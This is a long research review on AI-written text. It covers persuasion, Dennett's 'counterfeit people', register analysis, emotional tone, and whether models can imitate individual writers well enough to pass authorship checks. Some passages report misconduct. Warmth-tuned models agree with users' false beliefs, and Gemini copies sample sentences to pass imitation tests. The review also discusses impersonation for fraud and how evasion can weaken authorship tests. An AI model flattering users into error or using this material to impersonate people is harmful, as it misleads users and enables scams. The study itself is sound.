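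Hackenburg and his co-authors share some of these doubts. They say it is unclear whether people would keep up long political conversations with an AI outside a study. They also note that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, whereas much persuasion happens between friends, or between doctors and patients, where the relationship may affect how persuasive a message is.

They also can't show why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade a little, a long list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about, or listeners might take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. The last possibility is a problem for this view because listeners would then be responding to how well informed the speaker seemed, and Aristotle would have counted much of that as persuasion through character.

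### Voice and identity govern trust

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the most alarming case for this view in an essay for *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. He wrote that AI lets anybody make "counterfeit people", who can pass for real in many digital settings. He argued that democracy needs the informed consent of the governed, and that counterfeit people can undermine it by holding citizens' attention and exploiting their fears to talk them into policies that expose them to more manipulation. Citizens who tire of this may stop paying attention altogether, which also ends informed consent. Even if people learned to expose the fakes, the damage to trust would be enormous. He added that counterfeit people are weapons that, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.

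Dennett wanted the law to ban making counterfeit people and passing them on, much as it does with counterfeit money. He also proposed a watermark for AI output, similar to the pattern that protects most currencies from copying. Phones and computers would detect the watermark and warn the reader, who wouldn't have to recognise a machine by its style. He conceded that such a system would not be foolproof and that it might already be too late.

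Some readers of Daily Nous thought that Dennett's earlier philosophy weakened his case against machines that pose as people. He had long argued for the "intentional stance", on which a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict what it does. One reader asked on what principle he could call a chatbot counterfeit if treating it as a person is useful. Others replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person, so he could allow that a sophisticated machine has beliefs and still forbid it to pose as human. Another reply was that this usefulness is itself dangerous, because some people profit when the rest of us take the fakes for real. These replies seem right, because a ban on impersonation depends on what the machine leads people to think it is, whether or not it has beliefs.

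Researchers who study human-computer interaction make a narrower case about warmth. In its review of earlier work, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that a chatbot's warmth affects trust more than its competence does, and that warmth can nudge people to accept an AI's answer when they are unsure. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) warns that swindlers can exploit how real an agent seems for phishing and other scams.

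Warmth may also make a model less worthy of trust. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that models fine-tuned to sound warmer made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. Together with the research on trust, this suggests that a friendlier model could gain trust while deserving less of it. However, Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether users believed the models' answers.

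The argument is weakest in its step from trust to persuasion. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites a survey of research on spoken AI, which found that people generally prefer human-like voices and often trust them more, but that the evidence on whether these voices are more persuasive is inconsistent. People also differ in which style they trust. Some participants in *From Fixed to Flexible* preferred a rougher style, which they found more authentic.

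This view and the information view disagree about what persuades people, but much of their evidence comes from different situations. Hackenburg's participants were arguing about public policy with a stranger and could weigh each claim. A grandmother who gets a call from someone who sounds like her grandson and needs money has almost nothing to weigh except who is speaking. Each view is most plausible in the situations its evidence comes from. They conflict in the cases in between, such as a doctor's advice or a friend's opinion of a candidate, where people hear reasons from someone they already know.

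### Holding one view from each pair

A view on what a text proves doesn't settle what it persuades people to do. An employer may decide that application letters no longer show anything about applicants, and also believe that voters respond mainly to claims rather than style. She would stop asking for letters, and would fund fact-checking if she worried about elections. A forensic linguist may be confident of exposing an email forged in a company director's name, but expect the accounts department to have sent the money, persuaded by the familiar style, long before anyone asks for an analysis.

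The Stanford essay comes close to a different pairing. It argues that style no longer works as a public signal, and raises the concern that readers will now respond to familiar voices instead of reasons. Someone who accepts both claims will see little use in better detectors or more facts, and will look for ways to establish a speaker's identity or a text's history without relying on the wording.

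### The questions that divide them

Researchers could test how exact imitation is by mixing a writer's unpublished texts with imitations on the same subjects, then having the best attribution programs and people who know the writer try to sort them. The imitators should be allowed to use those programs to revise their work, and the researchers should exclude copied phrases. If nobody could sort the texts better than chance, the claim that imitation leaves traces would fail for that kind of writing. If the programs succeeded and the acquaintances failed, style would still be evidence of authorship, but only specialists could use it. Researchers would need to repeat the test for each new generation of models.

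Most comparisons of what makes a message persuasive change several things at once, since a longer message usually contains more claims and may also seem more expert. A better experiment would keep the claims identical while varying the warmth, the voice and the supposed speaker, then keep the speaker identical while varying the number of claims. It should include speakers the listeners already know. The information view predicts that changing the claims will matter more than changing the warmth, voice or speaker, and the trust view predicts the opposite.

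Effects found in the laboratory may not appear outside it, because paid participants have a reason to keep reading that a voter with a full inbox lacks. A real campaign could settle the question by using AI to contact some people at random and leaving others alone, with everyone contacted free to ignore the messages. Researchers would compare the two groups' votes, donations or opinions some months later. They would have to count the people who never replied, because leaving them out would again limit the test to people who pay attention to the messages.

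To find out what assisted text still reveals about its sender, researchers need an independent record of that person, such as a log of the drafting, a supervised test of ability or a private statement of opinion. They could then check how well the finished text predicts that record, and compare the result with that for text people wrote unaided. If careful and careless senders still produced noticeably different letters, writing would have kept some of its value as a signal even where a model had supplied most of the sentences. The results may differ for effort, ability and opinion.

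Robbins and Blundell argue on conceptual grounds that a model's words don't express any state of the model. They hold that communication conveys the desires, emotions or views of whoever is communicating, and that a model has none, so a chatbot that tells a user it will miss them expresses nothing. They think more computing power wouldn't change this. Anthropic's work on emotion vectors makes it possible to test part of the question. Researchers can steer a model's internal activity away from calm and see whether what it writes about itself changes along with its other behaviour. They would also have to separate the assistant's state from that of any character it was writing. If the words reliably followed the activity, they would express a state in the sense that they reported something that also affects what the model does. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance might ask for little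 more. Robbins and Blundell could accept the same result and still deny that the model had felt anything.

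## How wide a range of registers and emotions models can produce

A model will write a recognisable sermon, legal notice or chat between friends on request. Linguists compare such texts with human writing by counting grammatical features, mostly with a method that Douglas Biber published in 1988. They find that models change register but drift towards the same dense, explicit prose in most registers. Much of the drift seems to come from the training that turns a model into an assistant.

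### Biber's dimensions

A program counts 67 features in each text, such as contractions, past-tense verbs and passives. Biber looked for features that rise and fall together across 23 registers. Texts with many contractions also tend to use "I" and "you" often and have few long words, because people do all of these things in conversation. He called this group of features a dimension and named its two ends "involved" and "informational".

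Here are two complaints about the same man, one spoken and one written:

"I don't think he's coming. You know he forgets things."

"His absence from lectures reflects a general tendency towards forgetfulness."

The spoken and written complaints each have ten words. The spoken one has two contractions, an "I", a "you", two verbs of thinking and only one noun, and it leaves out an optional "that" twice. The written one has four nouns, two prepositions and an adjective in front of a noun, with no contractions and no "I" or "you". Its words average 6.6 letters, against 4.1 in the spoken one. The spoken complaint is far more involved on Biber's first dimension.

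Real scores need longer texts, usually several hundred words. The program converts each count to a rate per thousand words, then works out how many standard deviations that rate lies above or below the average for English:

score = total for the involved features − total for the informational features

Suppose that contractions average 15 per thousand words with a standard deviation of 20, and nouns average 180 with a standard deviation of 40. A chat with 55 contractions and 140 nouns per thousand words scores 2 − (−1) = 3. A report with 5 contractions and 260 nouns scores −0.5 − 2 = −2.5. The full dimension combines 28 features in this way. Biber's six main dimensions are:

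| Dimension | Contrast | Some of the features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved or informational | Contractions, "I" and "you"; nouns, long words |
| 2 | Narrative or non-narrative | Past-tense verbs, "he" and "she" |
| 3 | Explicit or dependent on the situation | Clauses with "which" or "whom"; words like "here" and "yesterday" |
| 4 | Openly persuasive or neutral | "Must", "will", "if" |
| 5 | Abstract or concrete | Passives, "however" |
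| 6 | Elaborated on the spot or tightly packed | "That" clauses after verbs, "this" and "those" |

### Which registers come closest

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 models the first 500 words of various British texts, including memoirs, news and romance, and asked them to continue in the same style. They then compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. The second halves of the human texts were themselves more informational on average than the first, so the researchers divided each model's average shift by the standard error of the shift between the two human halves. A standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so a score of 20 means that chance can't explain the shift, not that the model shifts twenty times as far as a person.

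The models had little trouble with narrative or the sixth dimension. Most of them moved texts towards the informational end of the first dimension. They failed most consistently on the third dimension, where they were too explicit. A person can write "leave it there when you're done" to a friend who knows where "there" is, but a model is more likely to name the place.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test. The models received only a description of the situation, such as the speakers' ages and jobs and the subject of their conversation, with no text to continue. Seven open models wrote conversations, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, stories and news reports. For each register, the researchers used all 67 features to compute a single distance between 600 model texts and 600 human ones, then compared it with the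 distance between two sets of human texts. Every model fell outside the human range in every register.

The models' how-to articles came much closer to the human range than their spoken conversations did. A simple classifier using only the feature counts could tell model conversations from real ones 98.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for how-to articles. The models' conversations were less involved than real ones, with too many nouns and long words. This comparison may understate the models' ability, because the human conversations were transcripts of real talk, while the models were only told to write a conversation, and a human writer given that instruction would also leave out most of the false starts.

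One story prompt was the question "So how did the Jeep end up in my rooftop office again?" A person on an online forum answered with a story in which a hungry student explains himself to a police officer, starting with his roommate's leftover pizza. Gemma 12B, a small Google model, wrote that the question "echoed in the cavernous space, bouncing off the glass walls". Its passage has ten adjectives before nouns, compared with two in the human passage. All three model passages that Nieth and colleagues print for this prompt contain present participial clauses, such as the one beginning with "bouncing", while the human passage contains none.

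### The grammar of the default style

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) measured how common this habit is. They gave six models about 500 words from each of thousands of texts, ranging from podcasts to academic articles, and asked them to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors did in their own next 500 words. It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often, and passives that don't say who acted about half as often.

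GPT-4o's vocabulary was just as distinctive. It used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Such words are unremarkable in a novel but look odd in a newspaper report or a television script. A classifier the researchers trained on the grammatical features mistook only 4.2% of model texts for human ones.

The study also tested Meta's Llama 3 both as a base model, which has had no post-training, and as the assistant Meta made from it. The base model's grammar was much closer to human grammar, while the assistant had picked up habits similar to GPT-4o's. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Milička and colleagues also found that the base version was closer to human writing when they tested a much larger Llama model. On average, its texts differed from the originals about as much as the two halves of the human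 authors' own texts differed from each other. So next-word prediction can teach a model a wide range of registers, and post-training seems to make much of that range harder to reach.

A base model does well when it has 500 words of genuine text to continue, but it tends not to follow a plain request. That makes base models less suited to writing people's letters, and it is why Nieth and colleagues left them out of their test.

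### Whether a better prompt repairs the gap

The wording of a prompt affects how much a model's writing differs between registers, but only to a limited extent. Dentella and colleagues used two different prompts to have ChatGPT-3.5 write student essays and Wikipedia entries. With one prompt, the essays and entries had such similar rates of function words that the main statistical measure couldn't separate them, although it easily separated human essays from human entries. The other prompt produced a clear difference between the two registers, but a smaller one than in human writing.

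Nieth and colleagues added up to three human examples to the prompt, which in most cases helped only slightly. Llama 8B was an exception. Its stories and news reports came much closer to human ones when it was given examples, and in conversation, one example helped it more than two or three did. They also rewrote the instructions for conversations in four other ways, changing their order and tone. This changed the distances from human text somewhat but left the ranking of the models the same.

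Milička and colleagues found that raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more random, had no systematic effect on register, but giving it a long set of background instructions did. When they gave GPT-3.5 the instructions that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own style with a short instruction.

Fine-tuning looks more promising. Reinhart's annotated reading list, *llm style*, describes a 2025 study by Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko in which training models on tweets greatly reduced the differences between the models' tweets and human ones.

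These results are all for English. In Czech, Milička and colleagues found much larger shifts, and some models could not produce usable text. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, scored about as badly as the worst models did in English.

### Newer models, and what the feature list leaves out

Most of these measurements come from models that their developers have since replaced. The newest models in Milička and colleagues' benchmark are GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and the newest that Reinhart and colleagues tested is GPT-4o. The exact figures probably don't hold for current assistants, which still have a default style, though it may have changed.

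Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They counted constructions known to slow readers down, several of which are not on Biber's list. One is a lifeless subject with a verb that normally describes a living creature, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." Others are nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and long strings of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator"). All nine models gave lifeless subjects such verbs more often than people do, and used more pairs of words that rarely or never occur together in human text.

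To check whether the subject matter required these constructions, the researchers had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back. Most of the constructions became rarer, so the model could have expressed the same content without them. But translation tends to make any prose plainer, so the comparison with human text is stronger evidence. A weakness of that comparison is that the researchers used film subtitles as the human standard for chat.

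Clark and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing become harder to read because training on mathematics and programming rewards correct answers whether or not they are clear, and because limits on length favour packing more into fewer words. They tested part of this idea by training a small model to turn event data into English sentences, with a penalty for length. Without a constraint keeping it close to its original style, the model dropped the optional "that" more than 98% of the time, whereas people keep or drop it depending on context. It also began to drop "that" in phrases that were not part of this training, such as "sure that". The experiment shows that a length penalty can have this effect, but not that one caused the habits of any commercial model.

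Claude Opus 5.5 went against the trend, scoring lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons, so a developer can apparently reduce these habits from one version to the next. Clark and colleagues didn't count participial clauses, so their results don't show whether the newer models still overuse them.

Their study also shows a limit of Biber's method. It counts only the features on its list, so a model could match people on all 67 and still overuse odd phrases such as "reader-patience budget". The counts also don't measure whether a joke is funny or a story makes sense. They are good evidence that two collections of text differ, but weaker evidence that they are alike.

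### Variety within a text and between texts

People write differently from one another, so a model that matches the average human text can still have a narrow range. In four of the five registers that Nieth and colleagues tested, the models' texts varied less than human texts did. In the fifth, conversation, they varied more than real conversations.

The sameness is easiest to see in fiction. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, including small versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4, and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. These include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and words for lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. The words are uncommon in published books and in the text that models first learn from. They appear in preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use in post-training,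 but lighthouse stories are infrequent even there. Many of the other stories in that data involve copyrighted characters or sex, and Reinhart suggests in his reading list that models learn to avoid those and fall back on what remains.

Readers notice similarities between model stories beyond the names. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people read a story and judged which of two others was closer to it as a narrative. They found model stories much more alike than human stories written from the same prompts, especially when the same model had written them. Telling a model what to avoid or raising the temperature did little to make the stories more varied.

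Models also repeat phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared eight million words of model text with eight million of human text. The ratio of distinct four-word sequences to all four-word sequences was 0.69 for the models and 0.89 for people. The models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times and the people 870 times. Massaro didn't match the two collections by topic, so some of the repetition may come from the prompts.

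A model can write each story in rich and varied language and still return to the same subject, such as a lighthouse, from one story to the next. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* reports that in the largest group of creative texts it compared, model writing scored 191 on a measure of vocabulary and human writing scored 97. The measure is roughly the number of words a text can run before it starts to repeat itself. This result is compatible with the story studies because it concerns variety within a single text, while they compare many texts.

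Human writing also loses variety when people let a model polish it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models rewrite stories and research abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The meaning hardly changed, but the variance in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%. They also found that this variance had declined on real platforms since ChatGPT's release, but on a local news site the amount of AI writing did not reliably predict the decline.

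Readers of a single text may not mind a narrower vocabulary. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked 20 experts to rate passages from research papers before and after GPT-3.5 revised them. The revised passages had a narrower vocabulary, but the experts found them clearer and more exciting overall, even though they expressed dislike of AI writing in their comments. An author may therefore gain a little from such revisions, and the loss of variety becomes noticeable only across many papers.

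### Asking for an emotion

Researchers have tested models less thoroughly on emotions than on registers. In one of the more careful studies, *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment*, Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B to write single sentences that each expressed one of 18 emotions, from "grateful" to "devastated", and included three set words, such as "finals", "semester" and "math". They specified the emotion as a word, an emoji, three numbers for its pleasantness, energy and sense of control, or the same three ratings in words such as "very high".

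For each model and each way of specifying the emotion, 25 to 29 people rated how well the sentences conveyed it on a scale from 1 to 5. Most emotions came across fairly well. When the emotion was given as a word, GPT-4 had trouble sounding excited or proud, and Llama had trouble sounding surprised or excited. When it was given as numbers, many more emotions came across poorly, including "anxious" and "angry".

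In another task, the judges saw an emotion and chose the best of four sentences, each written by the model from a different way of specifying that emotion. When the judges saw the emotion as a word, they picked the sentence written from that word 61.9% of the time for GPT-4 and 57.5% for Llama, compared with 25% by chance. The plain word was therefore the best instruction, but these figures are not rates of recognising an emotion, since all four sentences were supposed to express the same one. In one case, a model given the emoji for "anxious" wrote "I'm so happy I passed my math finals this semester!"

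Llama conveyed the emotion significantly better when prompted with "high" and "low" than with numbers such as +2.5. Researchers who can access a model's internal activity can set the strength of an emotion vector by number, but a user who wants a precise degree of feeling is better off writing "annoyed" or "furious" in the prompt. Both models in this study are now old, and a one-sentence test can't show whether a model could sustain grief or irritation over several pages.

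### When a program judges the emotion

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use software to evaluate texts. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on a language model to judge their emotional replies. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) supplemented its human ratings with an emotion classifier whose reported accuracy was only 66%. It also used the model that wrote the texts to rate how comprehensible they were.

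Such a test can be circular. If a model has learned that angry people shout, it will write anger as shouting, and a judge model with similar training will rate the result as angry. The judge's instructions can also build in the assumption that strong emotion is loud. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) had a model rate emotional intensity from 1 to 7, and described the top of the scale as "overwhelming emotion, hyperbolic, all-caps, exclamations". A widow's flat, two-line note about her husband's coat would get a low score, though many readers would find it intensely sad.

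Agreement between a model and a judge therefore shows that the two share a convention. To test whether people share it too, researchers need human judges and human writing for comparison. In *Reading with Intent* (2025), for example, a model changes the emotion of a human text and then changes it back, and people decide whether the original or the reconstruction conveys the emotion better.

### The pull towards a positive tone

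When nobody asks for an emotion, models have often written more cheerfully than people. Miletić and Falk cite two comparisons of human and model news writing, including *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, that found more positive sentiment in the models' versions. In his reading list, Reinhart describes a 2026 study he wrote with Mansfield and others, which used an emotion classifier to compare human and model texts. GPT-4o expressed significantly more approval and admiration than the human writers, while GPT-5's emotions were flattened.

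The bias is therefore not a fixed property of language models. It differs between two models from the same company, and Anthropic found in its work on emotion vectors that post-training had made Claude more subdued and less enthusiastic. The complaint that models always gush was fair for some assistants in 2024 but describes later ones poorly. The classifier in the Mansfield study also has the weaknesses of any automated judge.

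### Sympathy, and what it can cost

A well-worded message of sympathy can still fail to comfort, because readers also care who wrote it. In Khadpe and colleagues' experiments, people who sent thanks or apologies seemed less warm when a label mentioned AI. Ratings of unlabelled messages may therefore overstate how much the same words would comfort someone who knew their source. However, those experiments concerned a friend who used AI to write, and people may react differently to sympathy that comes openly from a chatbot.

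Making a model sympathetic by default can also make its answers less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer, then gave them questions with known answers, including medical ones. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. Fine-tuning for a colder tone did not have this effect, so the warmth caused the increase, not the extra training itself. The warm models still did about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so a developer who checked only those tests could release a warmer model without noticing that it made more errors.

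The reason may be the human writing that models learn from. People who want to be kind often soften an unwelcome fact or let a mistake pass, and a model that learns to sound kind may learn to do the same. That would fit the finding that the warm models were most likely to agree with a false belief when the user sounded sad. The five models included GPT-4o and several open models. All five now have successors, and developers may have learned how to make a model warm without making it less accurate. Until someone repeats the test on current models, developers should retest an assistant's accuracy after changing its tone.

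## Whether a model can pass as a particular writer

A model that can write a passable news report may still be unable to write like one particular reporter. Some researchers test this by running an imitation through authorship software to see whether it falls within the writer's usual range. Others show readers two imitations of the same writer and ask which is closer to the writer's style. The software has rejected most imitations based on a few samples of someone's writing, and trained readers also disliked them. But after researchers trained a model on an author's complete books, the same readers preferred its imitations to those by human writers.

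### Measuring how far apart two texts are

Much authorship software now compares style embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from texts. Developers train the network on writing by many people, such as Reddit users, so that it learns to produce similar lists for texts by the same person. Mosteller and Wallace could explain that "upon" was evidence of Hamilton's authorship, but the individual numbers in an embedding have no such plain meaning and are useful only for comparing one text with another.

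The usual comparison treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows:

cosine distance = 1 − cosine of the angle

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Drawn as an arrow, each list is 5 units long. Dividing 24 by 5 × 5 gives 0.96, and subtracting that from 1 gives a distance of 0.04. Arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0, and arrows at right angles have a distance of 1.

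To use the distance as a test, researchers need to know how far apart two texts by the same person usually are, and two texts by different people. Gupta and Ishihara measured both on Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. They paired two reviews by each person, made the same number of pairs from different people, and repeated the procedure ten times. Pairs by the same author averaged 0.197 and pairs by different authors 0.371. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265, so a new review closer than that to someone's known reviews would count as theirs.

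The test is sometimes wrong, because some people's reviews vary a lot and some strangers write alike. When a same-author pair was compared with a different-author pair, the same-author pair was closer about 96% of the time. The threshold applies only to that embedding and that kind of text. Two other embeddings that Gupta and Ishihara tried on the same reviews needed thresholds of 0.121 and 0.400.

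### Six models and a hundred reviewers

For the imitation test, Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 reviewers who wrote most consistently. They gave each model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked it to review a different kind of product in the same style. They used two prompts, a short one and one that listed aspects of style to imitate and forbade copying. With both prompts and two sets of samples for each reviewer, the six models wrote 2,400 reviews.

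Gemini 3 Pro passed the threshold with 32.5% of its reviews. Claude Opus 4.5 passed with 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast with 1.5%, while DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.2 never passed. The average distance from the samples was 0.300 for Gemini's reviews and 0.377 for Claude's, and the other models' reviews were farther away. So apart from Gemini's, the typical imitation was no closer to its target than a review by a random stranger.

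Much of Gemini's success came from copying. As a baseline, Gupta and Ishihara compared each reviewer's two sets of samples with each other and found 58 identical sentences across all 100 reviewers. Gemini's reviews shared 743 sentences with the samples under the short prompt, and 690 under the prompt that forbade copying. Sometimes it changed only a word or two of a sentence. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part".

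Most of the other models reused too few phrases from the samples, fewer than the reviewers reused from their own earlier reviews. People have favourite expressions, so a model that avoids every phrase in the samples leaves out part of what makes the writer recognisable. A fair test of imitation would allow a model to reuse phrases, but only about as often as the writer does.

Consistent writers were easier for five of the six models to imitate. The more a reviewer's samples differed from one another, the further the imitation was from them (a correlation of 0.66 for Gemini and between 0.37 and 0.51 for the other four). An unusual style made no reliable difference. The link with consistency may come partly from the method, because the same embedding measured both consistency and the success of the imitations, and a new text can't be close to all of a person's reviews if those reviews are far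 apart. If the link is real, the pass rates would probably be even lower for ordinary reviewers, because the study used only the most consistent ones.

### News, email, forums and blogs

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, compared four kinds of writing by 400 people: news articles, emails by employees of the energy company Enron, Reddit posts and personal blogs. They gave each model five samples of someone's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and asked it to write that text in the person's style. An authorship program then classified the model's version and the real one as having the same author or different authors. For comparison, they gave four of the six models the summary without samples. The table shows how often the program attributed both texts to the same author, as a range across models.

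| Kind of writing | With five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

In the news result, the program was probably responding mostly to content, because the model's version and the real article reported the same events. Without samples, the models had no information about how the journalist wrote, yet the program still accepted at least 93% of their articles (second column).

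In another test, a program had to pick the writer from all the authors in the collection. For GPT-4o's emails, the right person was among the program's top five guesses 60% of the time when the model had seen samples of that person's writing, and 29% when it hadn't. This is better evidence that the model had learned something about how people write, although for news the samples raised the figure only from 84% to 87%. Giving the models ten samples instead of two hardly improved the results. The emails were much harder to attribute to the right person when the samples were on the same subject as the new text, perhaps because such samples show less of a writer's range.

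A text can pass as a particular person's work without passing as human. The authorship program accepted 95% of GPT-4o's news articles as the imitated writer's work, but the AI detector GPTZero classified fewer than one in a thousand of them as human.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested whether GPT-4o could imitate a person's style without help from the content. From each of three collections (Enron emails, text messages and tweets), they took one person's text and had GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of each of the other people, so the content was the same for every target and came from none of them. Six authorship programs then calculated likelihood ratios, most of which favoured an author other than the target. This evidence was weakest for emails and strongest for tweets. An elaborate prompt, in which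 the model drafted several plans and voted for the best, worked no better than a one-sentence request.

Zeng and Nini point out that they used established forensic methods, while Wang and colleagues got their better results for email with a custom program. The shared content in Wang's test may matter at least as much as the difference in method.

Two of the six programs rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini found that the imitations had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the target's own writing, and they suspect that these two programs are partly detecting machine text. If so, the programs could wrongly conclude that another person wrote a message when its real author had only used a model to polish it.

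An imitator can copy a writer's visible habit without using it the way the writer does. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists saw that his served a different grammatical purpose.

All of these experiments used fairly simple requests. Gupta and Ishihara review earlier research showing that deliberate evasion can weaken authorship tests.

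### Training on an author's complete works

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning by having people judge imitations of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, three writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote imitations of up to 450 words, working from 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

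The judges saw one human passage and one model passage without labels. In the test of style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the imitation closer to it. In a separate test, they chose the better-written passage. The judges were the 28 writers who had taken part, none of whom judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees.

For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each passage, and trained the model to turn the summary back into the passage. They excluded the test passages from training. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) calculate in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as a prompt. Even so, training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of only $81.

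The study gives its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose readers choose the model's passage 74% of the time. Its odds are 74 to 26, or 2.85, and the odds of the human passage are 26 to 74, or 0.35. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, about 8.1. The study's odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means readers chose the model's passage about three times as often as the human one, not eight times. A ratio of 1 is an even split, and anything lower means readers preferred the human passage. The table converts all the ratios to percentages in this way.

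| How often readers chose the model's passage | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Closer in style, trained readers | 29% (odds ratio 0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Closer in style, general readers | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| Better written, trained readers | 26% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Better written, general readers | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

Trained readers reversed their preference on both style and quality, but much more strongly on style. General readers already liked the writing in the prompted passages, but they hardly agreed with one another about which passage was better, so the averages don't reflect how much their tastes differed. The amount of training text made little difference, although it ranged from two books by Tony Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami.

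Part of the change came from removing the model's own habits. Before fine-tuning, trained readers tended to reject the passages a detector rated most machine-like, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, this pattern largely disappeared. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which passages had come from a model, many said they could no longer confidently distinguish good AI writing from human writing.

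However, readers compared the model's passages only with those of human imitators. The researchers left out the author's real passage because readers might have recognised it or found it online. The study shows that a model can outdo skilled human imitators, but not that readers would take its work for Han Kang's. The fine-tuning result also rests on only 30 model passages, one for each author. The researchers replaced passages that copied the original or left out some of the required content, and they had GPT-4o correct grammatical errors and inconsistencies. These changes may have given the model a small advantage.

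### Why the results differ

Chakrabarty and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that fine-tuning matters, because they had the same kinds of readers judge both methods. The comparison isn't perfect, since the prompting test used three models, while the fine-tuning test used only GPT-4o and covered fewer authors. But the rise from 29% to 74% is probably too large for those differences to explain. Twenty excerpts in a prompt did not displace the models' default style, whereas fine-tuning can replace it.

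A model may also find it easier to pass as a famous writer, since its training data probably included a good deal of Salman Rushdie's work, whereas its only information about a private emailer comes from the samples in the prompt. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) shows how much current models retain about individual writers. Models were given a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well. The figure fell to 20% for authors it rated as moderately familiar, and to zero for the 91 stories by unknown authors.

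Many people who aren't famous are well known to a model in this sense. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It also named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous, unpublished reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, though subject matter probably helped, since researchers tend to review papers close to their own work. These results suggest that tests on obscure writers may underestimate how well a model could imitate someone who posts a lot online. They don't show that Fable could imitate the people it identified, because recognising a writer is easier than writing like one.

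The human and software tests also measured different things. Readers chose the closer of two imitations, so one had to win even if neither was good. The software checked whether an imitation was as close to the samples as the writer's own work would be. A fine-tuned passage could therefore beat every human imitator and still miss the software's threshold. Gemini passed it by reusing sentences, which a reader with the samples at hand would notice at once.

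None of these studies fine-tuned a model on the writing of an ordinary person. Two books were enough text to imitate Tulathimutte, and many people have sent that much email. The experiments do not show whether the method works as well on hurried messages as on edited prose, which matters for fraud by impersonation.

### Who can recognise machine text

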